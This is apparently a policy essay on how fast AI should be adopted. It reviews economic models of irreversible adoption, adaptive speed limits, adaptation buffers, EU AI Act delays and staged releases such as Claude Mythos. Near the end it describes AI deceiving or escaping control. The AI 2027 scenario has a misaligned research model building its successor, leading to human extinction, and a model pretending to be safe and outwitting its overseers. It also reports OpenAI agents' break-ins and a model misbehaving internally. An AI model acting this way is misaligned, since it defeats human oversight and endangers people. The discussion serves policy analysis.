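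For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it has about a 10% chance of striking in any given year. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is still coming drops to 8.4%, and after twenty years to 3.3%. Now suppose that banks would gain $10 million a year by switching. If the disaster struck, they would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, which would cost them $2 billion. In the first year the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $20 million, twice the gain, so banks should wait. After about eight quiet years the expected loss falls to $10 million and switching becomes worthwhile. A sector with the same gain that could lose only $800 million should switch immediately.

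The safest sectors therefore adopt the technology first and the rest follow, usually slowly to begin with and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. Jones's cut-offs depended heavily on how much people dislike risk, but Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is neutral about risk and is cautious entirely because adoption might be impossible to reverse.

Their most surprising result is that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. At a discount rate of 5%, an annual loss that starts at $1 million and grows by 2% a year forever has a present value of about $33 million. If it grows by 4% a year, the present value is $100 million. The benefits grow too, but waiting a year gives up only one year of them, while an irreversible disaster does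 damage in every later year. The result holds only if the damage outweighs the benefits once disaster strikes. Even then, it may not hold in the early years, when faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one.

Companies that pay for only part of the damage will adopt AI too fast, and possibly in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could still help by barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

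Two of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions limit what their model implies for AI. The first is that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology, which puts the model in the left-hand column of the table. They defend this as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The second is that the technology keeps improving at the same rate however few sectors use it. The model therefore supports caution in using existing AI systems, but it is little help in deciding whether to slow the development of future ones.

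### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans changed the first assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, society discovers a harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If nobody adopts AI, society learns nothing about the harm, however long it waits.

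Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods, and that a harmful AI also does damage of 400 in each. Society learns during the first period whether the AI is harmful and can drop it before the second, whose benefits count for 90% as much. If there were only one period, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. At a 30% chance, the first period has an expected value of 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20. But there is a 70% chance that the AI proves harmless and society keeps it, gaining the equivalent of 90 in the second period, which adds 0.7 × 90 = 63. The total is 43, so society should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it learns.

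Full adoption remains worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. In symbols, the cut-off is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. (Gans's 2024 draft prints the second plus sign as a minus, which does not follow from the payoffs in the draft.)

Society should be more careful about adopting AI if it cannot drop it later. With the same numbers, it should then adopt AI everywhere at once only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. Between 15% and 29%, it should adopt AI in part of the economy, and above 29%, not at all. At 20%, the best first step is to adopt AI in 69% of the economy.

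The one-tenth trial is worth 66.8 if it always reveals the truth. Under Gans's assumption, it detects a harmful system only one time in ten and is worth 18.2, slightly less than adopting everything now. The best trial would then cover 57% of the economy and be worth about 31. So a small trial is very useful if a few users are enough to expose the danger, but of little use if the danger becomes visible only at scale.

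Some of AI's dangers can be found while few people are using it, but others appear only after wide adoption. The restricted release of Claude Mythos exposed software vulnerabilities while only a few partners were using the model. But a trial of AI in a handful of companies shows little about what happens when every company cuts the same jobs. Failures that spread because many businesses rely on the same model also appear only after those businesses have adopted it.

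Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technology. He sets extinction aside, which makes sense because no one would survive to apply what was learned from it. He also points out that a government that chooses delay has to make sure learning happens, since a six-month wait would teach little if nobody ran tests.

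### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Until recently, economists modelled one kind of learning or the other. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both, and for dangers that appear only when the two combine. Doctors could not see the full effects of asbestos, for example, until many workers had breathed the dust and decades had passed. The effect of chatbots on how children learn to think may be another such danger.

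In the model, a company decides each year how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is too eager to scale up. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mix of them, but does not know what the company has learned in private or exactly how eager it is.

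Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology this year if it were in charge and had only its own information. That level becomes a cap, and the company may choose any level up to it, with no tax or subsidy. The regulator resets the cap as new evidence arrives from use or the passage of time. A minimum waiting period between model generations would be a crude version of this limit.

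The first theorem says that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit, considering everything the company might know or want. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can do no better than follow its own plan. The remaining step is to show that a company with private knowledge won't make things worse by going slower than the cap allows.

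Suppose that scaling up would earn 30 if the technology is safe and do damage of 200 if it isn't, and that the company would pay for a quarter of the damage. The company stops if it thinks the chance of harm is above 37.5%, while society would want it to stop at anything above about 13%. So whenever the company chooses to slow down, society would want it to as well. But a company that privately puts the chance at 25% will scale up to the cap when society would rather it stopped, and a company that has privately learned that its product is safe still has to wait.

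The second theorem concerns regulators who cannot commit to keeping a policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator would never have reason to replace it later, whatever has happened in the meantime. Other policies can match the adaptive cap's worst-case guarantee, such as the same cap with a fee that is refunded when the company reaches the cap. But the refund gives a company with bad news a reason to carry on, so a regulator who has already collected the fee would do better to change the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of technology levels is finite, the plain adaptive cap is the only time-consistent policy that matches this guarantee. The same regulator would have no reason to replace the cap, but an election could bring in a regulator with different aims who would.

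The theorems hold for a very wide range of ways to learn, which is their main strength, but they depend on other assumptions that are harder to accept for AI:

- The company is too eager, but otherwise wants what society wants. A company that holds back a safe product to protect an older one does not fit.
- The regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. Many rules measure the computing power that companies use in training, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers.
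- There is only one company. If several raced under the same cap, they would probably all just go up to it, which is the path the regulator chose anyway. A rival in a country that the regulator cannot reach is a much bigger problem, because the cap then no longer determines how far the technology advances.
- Doing without the technology costs nothing beyond the benefits forgone. Existing dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics, are missing.

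The theorems also don't show how strict the cap should be. That depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave estimates that differed more than a hundredfold. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide how strict the cap should be, who sets it and how it is enforced.

They do give an opinion on one past proposal, the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight they consider it premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The first reason is weaker than the second, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. In the example of the irreversible system, adopting it at once turns out well four times out of five, but that doesn't make it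 a good decision. They also wrote this in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Going slowly also gives society time to reduce the danger as well as study it, and the model covers this case. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in the worst case if a harmful technology gradually becomes safe as people write laws and build defences, and does so more slowly at larger scales.

### Building powers before using them

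A government that is unwilling to set a speed limit could still prepare to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four premises:

- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
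- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- The capacity to provide that oversight will take years to build.

Most of their measures would produce information. Companies would report test results and security measures to a government office, and auditors would check the reports. The law would protect employees who warned officials about serious dangers, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, help companies guard model weights against foreign spies, and hire far more experts. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which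 summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for frontier developers to report in ways that generate evidence.

Winter and Bullock's best example of the danger of acting early is a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and would use rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs.

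The example of the irreversible system shows how much such preparation could be worth. Adopting now is worth only 20 because a harmful system causes a loss of 300. If a well-prepared government could limit that loss to 50, adopting now would be worth 80 − 10 = 70, more than the one-tenth trial. If it could limit the loss only to 250, the value would be 30. The plan is attractive for harms that a competent government can contain, and much less so for harms that nobody can undo. It preserves the government's option to regulate, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry were concerned with the option not to take the irreversible step at all.

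Winter and Bullock's case for spending "almost unlimited" money is weaker. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost many times over. This resembles the reasoning Nordhaus criticised in Weitzman's theorem. An official with a fixed budget still has to know which measures help most. The reporting rules are a good idea simply because they cost so little.

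Winter and Bullock take seriously the fear that a government will abuse the powers it holds in reserve. They argue that audits and reports are hard to turn against political enemies, and they leave out broader emergency powers because they think the US government appears to have already abused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic. But a report can only reveal a danger, and if officials learned that a model was about to cause a disaster, they would need the kind of emergency power that the plan leaves out.

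The events of June 2026, two months after the essay, support both sides. The Commerce Department's improvised action against Anthropic's models was the kind of response Winter and Bullock had feared from an unprepared government. But the department relied on existing export controls, which shows that an administration can misuse the powers it already has even if it is given no new emergency powers. A narrow emergency power that courts and Congress can review, like the one Conner proposed, may therefore be safer than adding no new power at all.

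The new capacity may also come too late. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that they must, but this may become clear only after the harm has occurred, which is the evidence dilemma. They accept that capacity takes years to build, and note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023 and that both the United States and the European Union struggle to hire AI experts. If a government needs four years to prepare and a dangerous capability is three years away, it will be a year late even if it starts today. Slower development could give it the extra year. Winter and Bullock doubt that this would make the world safer, because authoritarian states would continue their own research.

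## How institutions adapt and what slow adaptation costs

A government that needs four years to prepare for a dangerous capability must complete several steps in that time. Someone must notice that a model can do something new and work out who could misuse it and how. Officials or managers must then agree on a response, engineers or lawyers must build it, and it must spread to everyone who needs it. Suppose that for a new kind of attack on hospital computers, noticing takes 2 months, understanding the threat 3, agreeing on a response 8, building it 6 and spreading it 12, or 31 months in total. Amdahl's law applies here as it does in laboratories, so an AI that could build the defence instantly would save only 6 months, because the other steps would still take 25.

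Adaptation means changes in laws, defences, skills and organisations that reduce the harm, or raise the benefit, from a given level of AI capability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) contrast it with measures that change the capability itself or who can use it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They sort adaptation against harm into three kinds. One harmful use they consider is a criminal using AI to write spear-phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving access to company files.

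- Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and courts can punish offenders heavily enough to deter others.
- Defence makes the attempt fail. Employees learn to recognise the emails, and very few of them can open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company might keep false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

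The same scheme applies to AI systems that gradually take over decisions in companies and governments. Regulators could keep AI out of some decisions until it has proved trustworthy, require a person to approve other decisions, or remove a harmful system from its role. Removal is a much less convincing remedy here than against phishing, because it works only if people still have the power to do it.

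Bernardi and colleagues expect control over capabilities to weaken as they get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But adaptation can be slow even when everyone knows what to do. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, institutions without enough money or skill, and countries that fail to work together.

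Since 2024, others have added money and a time limit. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to AI. A commitment of that size, which the foundation announced in October 2025, also covered medical research, so the amount for resilience may be much smaller. The time limit comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

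### The adaptation buffer

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that the cost of training the best model rises every year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip. Governments can therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but they can't keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long.

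Controls on nuclear weapons work better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that these controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

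She proposes that defenders use the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies rebuild their security. For biological weapons, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

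The length of the buffer depends on when defenders know what is coming and when attackers can get it. A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices. It can also delay the spread of those capabilities, and Toner supports limited efforts to do so. The buffer can end without warning if someone steals a model or finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

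In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. If freely available models have followed at close to the speeds below, that buffer may well be over. Toner doesn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves.

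### Models move in months and institutions in years

How long a buffer lasts depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they took to match closed models' scores. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for computer attack and defence. The table compares these lags with other speeds. The count of OpenAI's models comes from Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and the patching figures come from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Most of the European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

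| Change | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains another major model | 2022–2026 | About 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model matches an earlier closed one | December 2026 | 93 days |
| The same, for cyber capabilities | 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Organisations patch known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks | 2025 report | 32 days (median), with only 54% fully fixed |
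| EU passes the AI Act | April 2021 – July 2024 | 39 months |
| EU amends the AI Act | November 2025 – July 2026 | 8 months |
| European bodies publish the first technical standard for the Act | May 2023 – October 2026 | 41 months |

The open-weight lag varies by model and by test. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, measured by the length of software tasks models can complete, so the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can at the same date. For hacking, one of the two dangers Toner discusses in detail, the buffer is longer than for AI in general but still far shorter than the time Europe took to write one standard.

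Patching is relatively quick because someone else has already noticed the flaw, understood it and built the fix. Passing a law takes much longer, mostly because people have to agree. The EU's amendment shows that legislators can hurry when a deadline is close, though postponing duties is easier to agree on than creating them.

Progress at the frontier may also be speeding up. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR in November 2026, analysed OpenAI's record of log-perplexity (pretraining loss). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

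Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so this doesn't mean that the models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December, which reports that two capability indices show no break matching the one in the loss. It tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

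The change may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Progress would then jump suddenly and slow down again. gw is right that this explanation doesn't depend on AI systems helping with the research, but even a one-off jump leaves institutions with less time than they expected.

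Institutions have to notice a change before they can adapt to it, and these dates warn that they may notice late. The faster fall began in February, but outsiders couldn't see it until OpenAI published the data on 22 November, nine months later. An open-weight model can catch up with the frontier in less time than that. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI had hesitated to publish because competitors can see from the numbers where it stands. Other companies therefore have a good reason to keep theirs secret.

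### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use to assess borrowers. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

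The easiest way for a company to comply is to follow a technical document called a harmonised standard, because the company is then legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second four months later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. In October 2026 the standards bodies finally published one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose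 models and pointed companies to a code of practice instead.

European institutions had classified the risks and agreed on a law, but they had not built the tools for complying with it. The Commission wanted the duties to start once those tools were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Linking the start date to readiness avoids imposing duties that nobody knows how to meet, but it gives companies, which help write the standards, a reason to delay them. Fixed dates remove that incentive but risk another postponement in 2027.

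Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the reform as "more cosmetic than real" because it only gave Brussels more time. That criticism is fair for the high-risk duties, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

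The postponement leaves job applicants without the Act's protection against badly designed hiring systems for another 16 months. But if regulators had enforced the duties on time, companies would have had to guess what was expected of them, and smaller ones might have dropped useful systems rather than take the risk. By the summer of 2026 the delay was probably the better choice. The failure came earlier, when legislators set dates that left too little time to write the standards.

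### Harms that available defences would have stopped

The WannaCry attack of 2017, which predates today's AI, is a clear case of a defence that arrived in time but was not adopted widely enough. In March that year, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the British health department later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. The National Audit Office reported that every infected organisation could have protected itself with relatively simple action.

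The Verizon figures show that this weakness remains. Organisations had fully repaired only 54% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in devices such as firewalls, and half of the repairs took more than a month. Claude Mythos found thousands of flaws within weeks, but organisations still have to install the patches for them.

Evidence on AI-assisted attacks is thinner, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone whether a better defence would have stopped the attack. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. An electricity company can therefore adopt AI quickly but still be slow to protect itself from the threats AI creates.

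Suppose attackers get a suitable open-weight model 6 months after the capability first appears, hospitals finish their defences at 18 months, and preventable attacks cost $50 million a month in between. Slow adaptation then costs $600 million over the 12-month gap. Starting the work a month earlier, installing the defences a month faster or delaying the open-weight model by a month would each save $50 million, though delaying the model would also deny it to honest users for that month.

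### Benefits that hospitals and firms leave unused

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening suggests what health systems can lose by adopting AI slowly. Researchers led by Kristina Lång randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and picked out the scans that needed a second radiologist. In the trial's 2025 results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

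At those rates, a health service that screens a million women without the system finds about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. The number of lives at stake is much smaller and harder to know, because some of those cancers would never have made anyone ill. A follow-up in January 2026 found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

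In February 2025, Britain announced its own trial, with nearly 700,000 women, instead of adopting such systems everywhere. If the Swedish result holds in Britain, this choice delays the benefits for some women, but it also allows large-scale learning by doing. Waiting without a trial would be much harder to defend.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives two other examples of people holding back benefits: bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers (reported in Fortune, November 2026). A city that keeps such cars out gives up part of that reduction, and how much depends on how many human-driven trips the cars would replace.

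The evidence on ordinary firms covers use more than benefit. In the US Census Bureau's surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. A low share doesn't prove the other firms were mistaken, since many may have had no profitable use for AI at the time. The screening trial is better evidence of a missed benefit because it compared results with and without the system.

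### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think important technologies usually spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. After a capability is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them.

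On this view, there are limits on how quickly a technology can spread through an economy, and better models don't remove them. The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions such as hospitals and airlines need evidence that a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours.

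Newer evidence supports them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that models complete four times out of five was 33 times what OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times what Google saw. Real work is messier than a benchmark, even at companies with the best models and strong reasons to use them.

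*The missing quadrant* extends the argument and allows for faster progress. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously.

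Kapoor and colleagues say that few people both recognize delays like those in medical testing and look for ways to shorten them. If AI designs drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years. Some people ignore this, while others treat it as a reason to stop there. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether computer simulations or different regulatory procedures could speed up testing without making it less reliable. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't accept preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

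They also call resilience, which Bernardi and colleagues define as the capacity to adapt, "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They were announcing a new organisation to work on resilience, so they had a reason to stress the gap. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge suggests that money is becoming less scarce, but the unpatched firewalls and missing European standards support their claim.

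Institutions' slow adoption of AI protects people less than it may seem to. A hospital needs a budget, a contract, staff training and often a regulator's approval before it uses a new system, while a criminal needs none of these. Slow adoption may therefore delay benefits and defences more than attacks, and it is no reason to expect the harms to arrive slowly.

### When AI does the research

A more basic reply is that AI that automates AI research could avoid these limits. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without selling it to a cautious customer or waiting for a law. If each model speeds up the development of the next, capabilities could advance far while hospitals are still installing a system several generations old. A system that escaped human control would also not depend on customers adopting it.

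Sufficiently capable AI might also ease the limits outside the laboratory by drafting standards, simulating drug trials or running new firms that replace slow ones. This is more speculative, since faster drafting doesn't make legislators agree and a simulated trial is useful only if its predictions match what happens in patients. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if true, this wouldn't count against the evidence it presents.

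Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and have begun to test for it. In their first results, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. METR, by contrast, estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, though EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's role in the increase. Both findings can be true, because AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct.

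Institutions would struggle to keep up with AI progress well before AI replaced human researchers. Mozilla cites an average gap between open and closed models of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months, so both kinds of model gain about 2 points a month. If both improved twice as fast and stayed 8 points apart, open models would match a closed model's capabilities in about two months instead of four, while hospitals would still take just as long to patch their computers.

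The buffer could also grow. Suppose only the leading closed company doubles its speed, because nobody else has models good enough to help with research. After a year it will be 32 points ahead, and open-weight models will need another 16 months to reach the level it has at that point. Defenders would then have four times as long to prepare as they do now, provided that they know what to prepare for. If the company keeps the new capability secret for the first ten of those months, defenders will have only six months to prepare for it.

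## When holding back a finished model does harm

A company can unintentionally keep a capability from defenders by holding back a finished model. Companies usually delay a release to protect people from misuse, but some of the researchers who worry most about AI think such delays can leave society less safe.

### Many small steps or one large one

OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release each model, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next one. It was more hesitant in 2019, when it at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full one to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It then released larger versions in stages.

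OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, gives institutions time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. A sudden transition might leave society only "one shot to get it right".

This argument assumes that large steps do disproportionate harm. Suppose capability rises by four units a year, and the disruption from a release equals the square of the step. Four releases of one unit each cause 4 × 1² = 4 units of disruption, while a single yearly release causes 4² = 16. If disruption grew in proportion to the step, the total would be the same either way. And if every release also caused a fixed amount of disruption, because each hospital must test the new system and retrain its staff, the single yearly release would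 be better once that amount exceeded 4 units. For security, the assumption seems reasonable. A team that can repair 100 flaws a month can keep up with 100 new ones a month, but if 400 appear at once, 300 are still open a month later.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later tied the policy to a view of how AI progresses. If general intelligence came in one leap, people could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now explains its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 this way. If progress is continuous, people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this account. He says the GPT-2 release was already iterative, because OpenAI shared what it had learned at each stage.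 He seems to be right, since OpenAI delayed the full model by releasing it in small steps. GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that caution and iteration are opposites.

In 2023 OpenAI expected to change its plans if releasing models began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people. It has since added that it might limit a model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has built. In September 2026 it judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as a reason for stronger safeguards.

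OpenAI has also stretched the term "iterative deployment". Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies the term to a model that only some OpenAI staff could use. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored access. OpenAI learned a good deal from this, but hospitals and lawmakers could learn only what it chose to publish.

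On 18 November 2026 Altman was still defending the policy. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he called the break-ins by OpenAI's agents part of a learning process and argued that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. Twelve days later, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for building smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Iterative deployment can't enforce such a limit, because it governs how models reach the public, not how fast the company builds them.

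### The argument against delayed release

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a stronger version of the argument in the summer of 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* comes from people who think AI could take over the world, and its reasoning has five premises:

1. Institutions and the public learn mostly from models they can use.
2. A company that holds back a release keeps using the model and building the next one.
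3. The internal-public gap therefore grows.
4. A large gap concentrates power in the company and leaves everyone else unprepared for a bigger jump.
5. The gravest danger of losing control of AI arises while the company uses a model internally, and delaying the release does nothing about that.

The conclusion is conditional. Companies and governments should not delay a release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

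The fifth premise depends on how AI systems might build their successors. If a company lets a model do its AI research, and that model has unintended goals or secretly serves a few insiders, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to the next model. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after people could have intervened.

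In this scenario, safety tests just before release would come too late. A model able to take over could pretend to be safe, outwit the people deciding whether to release it, or escape from the company's computers. A very useful model would also be hard to hold back while competitors kept developing theirs. The author calls the recommendation tentative and says the piece is less polished than the topic deserves.

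### Fifteen weeks with Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is the best real-world test of the argument so far, because Anthropic first used the model privately, then shared it with partners, and only later released a model of the same class to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations gain access through Project Glasswing |
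| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order leads Anthropic to withdraw both |
| 1 July | Both return |
| 1 September | The public gets Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 stays with vetted partners |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its published safety assessment of the model, says that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The company wanted defenders to use it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the company promises up to $100 million in free use. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the project's growth in June.

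The public waited 105 days for access after staff began using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* puts the delay at "4 months and counting", but this leaves out the three days in June when anyone could use Fable 5. The paper tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

### Learning without access

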